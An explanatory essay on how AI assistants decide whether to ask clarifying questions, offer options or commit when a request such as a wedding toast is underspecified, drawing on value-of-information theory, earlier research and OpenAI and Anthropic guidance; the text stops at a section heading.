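# How an assistant should act when a user's standard of success is unstated

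## What does a request leave unsaid?

An underspecified request leaves out information needed to tell a good result from a poor one. People often send AI assistants such requests when they want a poem, a travel plan or a design. The assistant can ask what would count as good, show several different results and let the user choose, or settle on one interpretation and do the work. Decision theory is relevant to this choice because a question takes the user's time and a wrong guess leaves the user without a useful result. Psychology is relevant too, because people do not always know what they want before they see it. Training an assistant to choose well is also difficult in practice, because tasks like writing a poem have no answer key.

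When a user asks an assistant to "write a toast for my sister's wedding," the task is clear, and any current assistant can produce a fluent toast in seconds. But the user has not said whether the toast should tease or move people, how long it should last, or who will be in the room. The user also has not said how they will use the text. Some people will read it out word for word, and others want material for a speech of their own.

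Suppose the assistant writes two competent wedding toasts, with blanks for the names and family stories. One teases the bride for ninety seconds, and the other is earnest for four minutes. A user whose family members mock one another at every gathering would enjoy giving the teasing toast and would cringe at the earnest one, while a user whose sister has just come through a hard year might feel the reverse. An assistant can be good at writing toasts and still not know which of these users it is helping.

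*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists what requests commonly omit. Some items are about the result (angle, tone, purpose, level of detail, format, audience and length). The rest are about the person asking, such as their expertise, age, location and cultural background. Most of the list applies to the toast.

### Missing goals, missing details and double meanings

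*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests with an unclear goal from requests with a clear goal but missing details. "Help me work on this text" has an unclear goal, since the user may want a translation or a summary. "Recommend a laptop" has a clear goal but leaves out the budget and intended use. The request for a toast is also of this second kind. The distinction affects how useful a response is after a wrong guess. Someone who wanted a summary has no use for a translation, but someone who receives a toast that is too long can ask for a shorter version.

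Some factual questions have several correct readings. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) titled their paper *Who is the richest club in the championship?* after a real question in a widely used test set. The question does not specify the championship, the year, or what "richest" measures. The test set lists Manchester City as the correct answer, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City. When Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite such questions to allow only one reading, GPT-4o's score on that test set rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, measured by word overlap with the listed answers. The rewriting model could see those answers, so the gain is an upper bound. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, found a similar effect with 653 questions about photographs from Korean online forums. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original wording and 57.6% when the questions included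 what the askers had left out. Letting the model search the web with the original wording helped less.

In both experiments, completing the question made a single answer checkable, but a user can ask for a two-minute toast with gentle humour for sixty guests and countless toasts will still fit, some of which the user will like better than others. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) separates how much the user has specified from how many valid answers exist. It classes "Write a poem about AI" as correctly specified with an unlimited number of valid answers. That is right if any poem on the subject will do, but a user who would enjoy a sonnet and dislike free verse has still left something out. For creative work, the distinction that matters is between a valid poem and a poem this user likes.

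Missing details are also harder to notice than double meanings. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, while missing information leaves no trace in the wording, and a model can fill the gap with an assumption and answer confidently. The blanks for names in the two toasts are obvious, but an unstated tone leaves no blank because every toast has some tone.

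### How common such requests are

Estimates of how many requests leave something unsaid depend heavily on the definition. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to test language models and had GPT-4o label them; a request could have more than one label. It labelled 18% incomplete (lacking something essential for any response), 19% subjective and 76% open-ended (allowing many detailed answers). The researchers then asked three models whether each request needed further context. All three answered yes for 1,881 requests, just over half.

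Kirsten and colleagues report a higher figure. GPT-4o classified more than 75% of 500 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, as underspecified, meaning they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. The sample contained only English questions of 15 to 100 characters that ended in a question mark, which excludes most requests like "write me a toast". Questions this short also probably leave out more than longer ones do. Zhang and colleagues report that over half of 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, but they do not explain how they counted them.

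A fair reading of these numbers is that between half and three quarters of requests are underspecified, if the term includes requests an assistant could answer but might answer badly. If it covers only requests that nobody could sensibly answer, the figure falls to about a fifth. The toast request counts as underspecified only under the broader definition. None of the figures isolates creative requests, though, and in both documented studies language models labeled the requests from their wording. Nobody asked the users what they had in mind.

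### Three people who send the same request

What they had in mind matters a good deal. Imagine that three people send the toast request on the same afternoon.

Anna wants a two-minute toast with dry humour and no mention of her sister's first marriage. She did not write this down because it seemed too obvious to mention. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people do not omit details at random and often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when the assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. Asking Anna a question works well because she can answer "Should it be funny or sincere?" in a moment, and her answer improves the toast.

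Ben wants the toast to be good and would know a bad one if he heard it, but he has no settled standard. He has an unformed preference, which he cannot yet state and may discover or build by seeing examples. If the assistant asks what tone he would like, he will say he is not sure, so he needs something to react to. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is built around this problem. It gives the example of a user who wants a personal essay but cannot say what kind of "unique tone" would suit, and finds out only by reacting to drafts that are too emotional and then too distant.

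Carla has a seating plan to finish and does not mind which toast she gets, as long as it is decent. The assistant should write just one, because a question would interrupt her and a choice of three would make her decide something she wanted to delegate.

Counting people like Carla is harder than it looks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI system might take on, and asked those who wanted at least some automation how the system should do the task. In 48% of the usable answers people wanted it to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they wanted help or collaboration; many answers included both. But people who want the system to do the work, as Anna wants the assistant to write the toast, may still have a view of the result. In 16% of the answers people asked the system to adapt to their preferences,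 history or circumstances.

There are no sharp boundaries between a settled standard, an unformed preference and indifference, and one person can have all three in the same request. A best man who asks for a speech may have a firm limit of three minutes from the venue, no idea what tone he wants, and no interest in whether the text arrives as paragraphs or bullet points. So it is better to apply the three categories to each missing detail separately.

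Even people's later behaviour may not reveal whether they had left a preference unstated or had not yet formed it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a question after reading an AI research tool's answer. In 176 of them the final wording added information, and in a third of those the original question had lacked a preference, for instance about evaluation criteria or the format of the answer. The researchers may have held these preferences all along, or reading the first answer may have given them the idea.

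### Asking, offering options and committing

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks the user, before or during the work, to learn what the user wants. Researchers often summarise how an assistant uses these questions by its ask rate, the share of requests to which it responds with one.

Offering options means showing two or more results or sketches that differ in a way the user may care about. Three earnest toasts that differ only in their adjectives amount to one option. For factual questions, an assistant can instead list the possible readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a model to give up to five interpretations of an unclear question, each with its own answer. This works because a user with a definite question can pick out the reading they meant, whereas Ben would choose between toasts by noticing which one he likes.

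Committing means choosing one interpretation and producing the work. The assistant may do this silently, or it may add a stated assumption, which is a guess about the user's wishes made openly so that the user can correct it. Silent commitment is riskier for Anna, who may not realise that the assistant had a choice about the tone and may conclude that it writes poor toasts.

Assistants can mix these responses. Often the assistant writes a full toast and then asks whether the user would like it funnier. The user gets a toast even if they don't reply, but must read all of it before answering the question. The assistant can also write the toast and note that it assumed a two-minute speech, a mixed audience of family and friends, and a warm tone with one joke. Anna can correct the assumptions in half a sentence, Carla can ignore the note, and Ben gets less from it than from the toast.

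Short sketches before a full version suit him better. The assistant might write three two-line openings, one teasing, one sentimental and one that begins with a childhood story, and complete whichever he picks. He then reads six lines instead of three whole toasts, though Carla would find even six a nuisance. An opening may also give him a poor idea of how four minutes in that style would feel.

### How training turns a response into a score

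Developers shape these habits partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses to a request, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The high-scoring responses may or may not be what users want.

Some tasks have a verifier, a procedure that scores an output by checking whether it is correct. A unit test runs a piece of code and checks the result, and a proof checker tests each step of a mathematical argument. A program could confirm that a toast is under 300 words, but not that the sister will like it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of the request "design a compelling logo", where success is a matter of preference, so a person typically has to supply the values and give feedback in rounds.

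Where no verifier exists, developers can use a reward model. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and the reward model learns from many such judgements to score new responses, as *RubricHub* (2026) explains in its survey of training methods. The people comparing wedding toasts would not know the couple. From their judgements, a reward model can learn that they tend to prefer warm toasts to stiff ones, but not that Anna dislikes sentiment.

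Another approach breaks quality into parts using a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a person or a model scores an output. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a model judge, which is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare outputs, decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric for the toast gives weight 2 to naming the couple correctly, 1 to staying under two minutes and 1 to including a joke. A short, accurate toast with no joke scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75. If the user wanted no jokes, the third criterion should not be in the rubric, and without it the same toast scores 1. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to supply the information that the user left out. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes another drawback, which is that rubric-based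 training depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

Developers can use any of these procedures to score a finished toast, but to score a question they need someone to answer it. They often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user, usually with a hidden goal. In VagueBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user has a complete request and reveals a hidden detail only when the assistant's question matches it. It answers other questions with replies such as "you decide for me". Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that starts with a vague wish and cannot name a more specific one until the assistant's questions or drafts have brought it up. The assistant's reward is the number of specific wishes that emerge at each turn, minus a penalty for long replies. Training with the first simulated user gives an assistant practice with people like Anna, and the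 second with people like Ben. Neither represents Carla, because both always have unstated wishes behind a vague request for the assistant to uncover.

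## When is a question worth its cost?

An assistant that receives the toast request cannot tell whether Anna, Ben or Carla sent it, and a response that suits one of them may annoy another. To decide whether to ask, the assistant can use a concept from decision theory called the value of information, which is the expected gain in the final result from learning something before acting. A question is worth asking when this gain outweighs the time and attention the question takes from the user.

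### The value-of-information formula

Suppose the assistant is considering a question q. In simplified notation, the formula that *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* takes as the basis for training an assistant is

VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

EU(a) is the expected utility of producing result a. To calculate it, the assistant judges how good the result would be for each thing the user might want, then averages these judgements, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The part after the minus sign is the value of the best result the assistant could produce now. The part before it sums over the answers y that the user might give. For each answer, the assistant revises its beliefs, finds the best result given those beliefs, and weights its value by P(y | q), the probability of that answer.

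Because the "max" is inside the sum, the assistant can produce a different result after each answer, and the whole gain comes from this freedom. If the assistant would write the same toast whatever the user replied, the question has no value. Its value can't be negative either, since the assistant can ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows this for questions that change only what the assistant knows. The argument does not cover questions that irritate the user, which might also lower the user's opinion of the toast.

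The formula leaves out the cost of asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed cost from the value of each candidate question. Their assistant asks the question with the highest net value. If no question is worth more than its cost, the assistant stops asking and commits to a decision. They trace the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 textbook on statistical decisions.

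The utilities reflect the stakes of the task. Dong and colleagues had an assistant guess an animal, with a reward of 1 for the right answer, and diagnose an illness from records of real conversations between doctors and patients, with a reward of 10. The penalty for asking a question was the same in both tasks. In the diagnosis task, the assistant kept asking even when it expected to gain only a moderate amount of information, because a small improvement in its chance of being right was worth ten times as much as in the animal task. A simpler rule, such as asking until the assistant is 90% confident, would treat the two tasks alike.

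A question can also be informative without being valuable. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives the example of a user who requests an image of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and either answer would settle something the request left open. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the answer about the table is probably worth more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their assistant, which estimates the value of information, with two others that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the other two were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

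### The toast in numbers

Suppose a toast in the right tone is worth 10 to the user. The assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the user wants a funny toast and a 0.4 probability that they want a sentimental one. If the tone is wrong, the user loses L, which might represent the trouble of getting a revision or the embarrassment of giving a toast that goes badly.

If the assistant commits, it should write the funny toast. It will be wrong four times in ten, so committing yields 10 − 0.4L.

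Asking "Should it be funny or sentimental?" lowers the value to the user by 0.5. Anna could answer and Ben could not, so we take the chance of a useful answer to be one half. The toast is worth 10 with a useful answer. Otherwise the assistant writes the funny toast, which is worth 10 − 0.4L on average. Averaging the two and subtracting 0.5 for the question gives asking an expected value of 9.5 − 0.2L.

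The assistant could also show two short sketches, one in each tone. Reading them lowers the result by 0.8, a little more than answering a question does, but suppose they always reveal the user's preference, even Ben's. The result is then 9.2 whatever L is.

| Response | Expected value | Serious mistake (L = 6) | Cheap revision (L = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a funny toast | 10 − 0.4L | 7.6 | 9.4 |
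| Ask, and the user can answer half the time | 9.5 − 0.2L | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Show two sketches | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Ask, and the user can always answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the user can answer the question only half the time, offering the sketches works best when a mistake is serious, and committing to one version works best when revision is easy. If the user can always answer, asking works best in both cases.

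Asking Ben a question he cannot answer is a poor choice at every value of L. Committing is best when L is below 2, and the sketches are best above that. Asking can be the best choice at some value of L only if the user can answer more than 62.5% of the time, and when L is 6 the user must be able to answer more than 87.5% of the time. So before asking about tone, an assistant needs some reason to think that the user has a tone in mind.

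For Carla, L = 0 because she is happy with either toast, so committing yields the full 10 and anything else wastes her time. The example's assumptions favor the sketches, though. The 0.8 is too low if comparing drafts tires the user, and the 9.2 is too high if two-line sketches sometimes mislead.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

Researchers applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants long before today's language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

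Horvitz gave each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants help with scheduling, the expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The expressions for waiting and asking have the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against p, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current value of p. Acting is the best option if the user wants help and the worst if the user does not. Asking falls in between, because it delays a user who wants the appointment but disturbs an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar window would. Asking is therefore usually best over a middle range of probabilities.

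In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0.2 if not, waiting is worth 0.4 if the user wants help and 0.8 if not, and asking is worth 0.85 if the user wants help and 0.6 if not. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the program should wait when p is below about 0.31, act when it is above about 0.73, and ask in between. An unwanted window does more harm if the user is concentrating on another task. Lowering the value of unwanted action from 0.2 to 0 raises the upper threshold to 0.8, so the program asks in some cases where it would otherwise have acted. A large screen has the opposite effect because the window hides less of the user's work. Horvitz let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

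The timing of an offer also affects how much it disrupts the user. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at a message before turning to the calendar. This time increased with message length, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

Two of Horvitz's twelve principles apply directly to the toast. One is to limit the harm from poor guesses, which means reducing L. The other is to match the precision of the help to the information the program has. Horvitz reasons that doing a smaller task correctly is better than doing a larger one that the user has to undo. When LookOut could not determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. An assistant does much the same when it writes three openings instead of a complete toast.

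LookOut's problem was simpler than the toast in one respect, because LookOut only had to ask whether the user wanted a known service. Horvitz could therefore directly assign a value to asking. An assistant that could ask about the toast's tone, length or audience needs the full formula, because each question leads to different answers and different toasts.

### Questions that pay off only in sequence

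The formula assumes that the assistant asks one question and then acts. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) removes this assumption. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function. At each step, the system can ask another question or end the process by making a final decision. The model penalizes each question according to how hard the user will find it, and allows for wrong answers. A question's value therefore includes the value of later questions that its answer makes worthwhile.

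Boutilier's example has six possible outcomes arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the system does not know which two the user prefers. For each neighbouring pair, the system can make a risky decision that leads to either outcome with equal probability. It can also make a safe decision that yields an outcome worth about 0.75.

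At the start, any risky decision is worth only 0.35 on average, so the system prefers the safe one. The most that one reliable answer can do is identify one of the two valued outcomes. That leaves two possible pairs, and the best risky decision rises to 0.725, which is still less than 0.75. Since no single answer can change the decision, the one-step formula gives every question a value of zero, and the system asks nothing. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and make a decision worth 0.95 available. At 0.02 per question, the system would pay at most 0.06 for a gain of 0.2. (These figures ignore the 3% error rate that Boutilier assumed for answers.)

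Two questions can be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone. For a wedding toast, the safe choice is a warm, conventional one. Learning that the bride loves being teased may not justify a roast, because the groom's grandparents might be appalled. Learning that the guests are hard to shock may not justify one either, because the bride might hate it. An assistant that evaluates each question separately could skip both and write the conventional toast, although the two answers together would have led to a much better one.

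Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computation, which is why many systems do not do it. Boutilier had to approximate the solution, and even for a problem with four outcomes, the advance computation took more than three hours on a computer of the time. The resulting system usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too loose.

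### When the best options are also the best question

When an assistant shows the user several toasts, the user may find one they like, and the assistant can learn about their taste from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that, under certain conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. This may be surprising, because a choice between a savage roast and a tearful tribute would reveal a lot about the user's taste, but few people would want to read out either one.

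The result depends on two ways of valuing a set of options. As a recommendation, a set is worth the expected utility of the option the user picks from it. As a question, it is worth the expected utility of the best option the assistant can deliver after seeing the pick, which may be outside the set. A set is never worth less as a question than as a recommendation, because the assistant can always deliver what the user picked.

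The proof replaces each option in a set with the assistant's best response to the user picking that option. With the roast and the tribute, the best response to picking the roast might be a gently teasing toast, and the best response to picking the tribute might be a warm toast with one sad moment. If the assistant shows the user those two toasts instead, someone who would have ended up with the teasing toast can pick it directly. Someone who would have picked the roast but would prefer the warm toast can now choose that one and is better off. So the new pair, used as a recommendation, is worth at least as much as the old pair used as a question. The same replacement works for any set, so no set can be worth more as a question than the best recommendation set.

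Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, give the conditions in full:

- The user makes one choice from a set of fixed size, and the assistant then delivers its final result.
- The assistant can deliver any option that it shows.
- The assistant represents its uncertainty as probabilities over what the user might value. A parallel result covers systems that use no probabilities and try to limit the worst-case loss.
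- The user picks the best option in the set without error.

The last condition can be relaxed. If the user picks each inferior option with the same small probability, the result still holds, provided that the assistant may also consider smaller sets. If the user makes more mistakes when options are close in value, which is more realistic, the best recommendation set is nearly the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier give an upper limit on the shortfall. For two options, that limit equals a difference in quality so small that the user would pick the better option only 57% of the time.

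An assistant should therefore choose options so that each kind of user it considers likely will find a good one, rather than list the options that are most promising individually. In the toast example, every funny toast has a 60% chance of suiting the user and every sentimental one has a 40% chance, so a ranking would put two funny toasts at the top. Offering those two would fail four users in ten, while offering one of each tone would give every user a toast that suits them, and their choice would show which tone they wanted.

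The result also makes good questions much easier to compute. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports an experiment with 506 options in which finding the most informative set directly took two weeks. A local search based on the proof's replacement step took 0.05 seconds, though it does not guarantee the best set.

The theorem compares sets of options only with other sets of options. It ignores the effort of reading them, so it does not show that two toasts are better than one toast or a direct question. It also does not cover sketches such as a two-line opening, because the assistant could not deliver one as the final toast. It assumes that the user's preferences are fixed before the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge research in behavioural economics suggesting that people often construct preferences while deciding, as Ben does, but argue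 that a system still needs methods for finding out what those preferences are.

### Where the numbers come from

The toast example gave the probabilities, utilities and costs. An assistant has to estimate them, and current systems mostly get the estimates from a language model. In the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, the model generates several interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a question, drafts a result for each answer and scores the drafts.

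These estimates can be good enough to help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the system on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When the prompt also included examples of other users' preferences, the system satisfied between 56% and 59%. A model trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results do not show how real people would feel about the questions.

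The same study tested a lower L by letting the user correct a wrong answer in one version of the factual task, while in another the conversation ended with the assistant's answer. A correction gives the assistant information, as a reply to a question does, so the system adds the expected value of a second attempt to the value of acting now. With a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, the system asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose under every other method in that comparison.

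The burden of interrupting someone is harder to estimate, and each study simplifies it differently. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on word count and exempt messages under a set length. Neither measure distinguishes between a user planning a speech at leisure and one already in the taxi to the reception, though Horvitz's thresholds could.

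If the user can always answer, asking is better than committing as long as the question's cost is below 0.4L. How accurately the assistant must estimate that cost depends on L. When L is 6, the limit is 2.4, so a rough estimate is enough. When L is 1.5, the limit is 0.6, so estimating the cost at 0.7 instead of 0.5 changes the decision from asking to committing.

Dong and colleagues' results suggest that errors in estimating what an answer is worth do the most damage when the penalty for asking is high. They compared their method with simpler rules tuned separately for each penalty, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks. At a penalty of 0.05 per question, their method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best tuned rule. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An assistant with accurate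 estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated what the answers would be worth. Its stated probabilities were also less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

Both recent systems look only one question ahead, so they can miss pairs of questions like the ones about the bride and the guests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

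Overconfidence causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure the user wants a funny toast, but 40% of the people who send this request want a sentimental one. With L at 6 and a user who can always answer, the assistant values the question at 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which is less than the cost of 0.5, so it commits. It expects a result worth 9.88 but gets 7.6 on average, when asking would have yielded 9.5. More careful calculation would not help, because the assistant uses the same mistaken belief to value every question.

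Failing to consider an interpretation has the same effect as wrongly ruling it out. In the factual task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system worked with five interpretations at a time. If none of the interpretations on an assistant's list includes a sister whose first marriage nobody should mention, asking Anna what to leave out will seem worthless. She would then have to notice the reference to the marriage in the finished toast and object to it.

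## What are assistants told to do, and what do they do?

Developers guide their assistants in ordinary language, without giving them numbers for how bad a question or a wrong guess would be. They train their models to follow long public documents that describe the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They also place a shorter text, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and the model reads it together with the user's request.

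### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) treats the choice between asking and assuming much as Horvitz did. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It should first try to fill the gap from the conversation, the user's files or a web search, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. Instead of asking a trivial question, it may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. It should usually attempt the work and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous or difficult. Where it can, it should ask and work at the same time.

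In terms of the toast calculation, OpenAI tells the assistant to commit when L is small and ask when L is large, and lets the assistant estimate L.

OpenAI classes this advice as a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document, which a user can override implicitly. For example, a user who writes that their taxi is at the door has given the assistant a good reason to skip its questions. The advice on questions applies only to live conversation. If a greeting-card website's software requests a toast in a fixed format, the assistant should write one even if the request is ambiguous, because there may be nobody to answer a question.

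Much of the guidance is in the examples, which OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations. In one, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume Rochester, New York, list the colleges and invite a correction. Asking which Rochester the user means is a violation. In another, a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, a name shared by two American teams and a Japanese one. The assistant should ask which team the user means, unless it remembers that the user follows the San Francisco team. Guessing without such context is a violation. OpenAI does not explain why the two cases differ. The reason is probably that the user is more likely to mean Rochester, New York, than another Rochester, while the Giants could easily be the baseball team or the American football team.

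### The Valentine's card and the bakery tweet

One example closely resembles the wedding toast. A user asks for help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband and gives no other details. In the reply OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, and whether the user would like to mention any memories or qualities. It does not write a card. The reply marked as a violation is a finished card full of stock phrases about love and laughter, with a blank for the husband's name. OpenAI comments that a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation.

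This is hard to reconcile with the general advice to attempt the task first. A bad card takes only a few seconds to read, and the user could have asked for changes, so L looks small. In a section on creativity, the document also gives an example in which the assistant does attempt the task first. A bakery wants a tweet announcing a 40% discount for Mother's Day. The compliant reply gives three tweets and labels each by its purpose: one highlights particular pastries, one presents them as a gift, and one is cheeky. It then asks whether the user would like to include anything about the brand. The reply classed as a violation is a single flat sentence repeating the discount. Similarly, a user who wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas property gets three suggestions and is asked whether any of them appeals.

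The two examples may differ because different kinds of information are missing. The bakery has supplied the facts, and the remaining choice is mostly a matter of taste, which the user can settle by looking at three tweets. The card needs facts about the husband that only the user has, and drafts in different tones wouldn't supply them. If that is the reason, an assistant should ask for private facts and show options for taste, though OpenAI doesn't state such a rule. A toast needs both. The story about the sister has to come from the user, and the assistant could settle the tone by asking a question or showing a set of sketches.

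The card example is also weaker evidence for asking than it appears, because OpenAI compares the questions with a card that nobody would want to send. A better alternative would follow the general advice and the tweet example by offering two short openings in different tones and then asking for a memory.

The bakery example continues for one more turn. The user answers yes to the question about the brand and asks for a line about free shipping, without choosing among the three tweets. The compliant reply adds the line to the second tweet and drops the other two. So the assistant chooses for the user once the user seems content to move on. Someone like Carla would be grateful for this, and anyone who preferred the cheeky version can still say so.

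OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how assistants should interact with teenagers and handle false premises, removed advice for older models, and added a section on capabilities and limits. The notes otherwise mention only small changes and copy edits, and list nothing about clarifying questions.

### Anthropic's constitution

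*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to attend to several things a user wants. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the user is asking for, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the motives behind the request. Background desiderata are implicit standards for the response, such as keeping to the programming language the user is already working in.

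For the toast, the immediate desire is a text to read out. The final goal might be a speech that pleases the sister and does not embarrass the speaker. Anna's wish to avoid the first marriage is a background standard, which Askell and Carlsmith describe in the constitution as something the user might not mention even when asked to spell out their goals. A broad question such as "What are you hoping for?" could therefore fail to bring up the detail that would ruin Anna's toast. Claude would have to infer it or ask specifically whether there is anything to leave out.

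The constitution also says that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, so replying with one would be too literal. But a user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Askell and Carlsmith deliberately leave Claude to judge how much ambiguity justifies a question and how many questions are too many. They generally prefer judgement to rules, and reserve firm rules for cases such as those where mistakes would be severe.

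### Anthropic's system prompts

The system prompts are more specific. Anthropic's chat apps give Claude Opus 5 a prompt, dated November 9, 2026, that appears in English in the Indonesian edition of the company's documentation (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). According to the prompt, Claude does not always ask questions. When it does, it avoids asking more than one per response, and it tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification.

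For over a year, Anthropic has told its assistants to attempt a request before asking for clarification, but it has not always limited the number of questions they may ask. Its 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 included both rules. The prompt for a more capable model, dated September 1 and published in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), keeps the first rule but not the limit.

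The strongest wording dates from April 2026. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a new passage telling Claude that when minor details are missing, people typically want a reasonable attempt, not "to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable" without the missing information, such as when the user refers to an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as search or a calendar could supply the answer, Claude should use it before asking. The November prompt for Opus 5 does not include this passage.

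"Unanswerable" is a much stricter test than the constitution's "genuine ambiguity". A request about the Giants is ambiguous, but an assistant could answer it by listing all three rosters. The toast request is also answerable, so under the April wording Claude should write a toast and let Anna correct it. Under the constitution, what Claude should do depends largely on whether two equally plausible tones count as genuine ambiguity or just a detail to fill in.

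When a mistake could hurt someone, Anthropic decides for Claude whether to ask first. In the November prompt, it tells Claude to ask for a child's age and weight if a user wants to know about a medicine for the child and gives neither. If a user wants help deciding how to vote and has said nothing about their views, Claude is told to give a short neutral overview first and then ask what matters most to them. Both rules roughly match the value-of-information formula, because L is very large for a wrong dose and small for an overview that is too general.

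The one-question limit would rule out OpenAI's model answer to the Valentine's request, which contains questions about both the tone and memories. The assistant would also need two exchanges to ask questions whose answers are useful only together, like the ones about the bride and the guests. But the limit protects users from a long list of questions and forces the assistant to pick the one that matters most.

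None of these prompts has a rule about unstated taste in creative work. The closest thing is a pair of examples illustrating the copyright rules in Anthropic's September prompt for Fable 5.1. In one, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and draws an original skateboarding axolotl instead, without asking whether the parent's son would like it. In the other, a user wants a copy of a famous picture-book cover, and Claude offers two alternatives and asks what title the user would like. The prompt doesn't discuss why Claude makes the choice itself in the first example but offers options in the second. A banner takes little time to redraw, which may be reason enough to draw one without asking.

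Assistants can also have a built-in tool for asking users questions. When Willison had Claude list the tools in its chat app, one was called `ask_user_input_v0`, which suggests that it serves this purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example in which a developer provides a similar tool in a coding product. The user wants more efficient code, and the assistant uses the tool to ask whether they mean time or space.

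A full comparison between companies is impossible because, as Willison noted in April, Anthropic is the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. OpenAI's and Google's chat assistants also follow system prompts, but outsiders have no official copy to check their behaviour against.

### How VagueBench removes information

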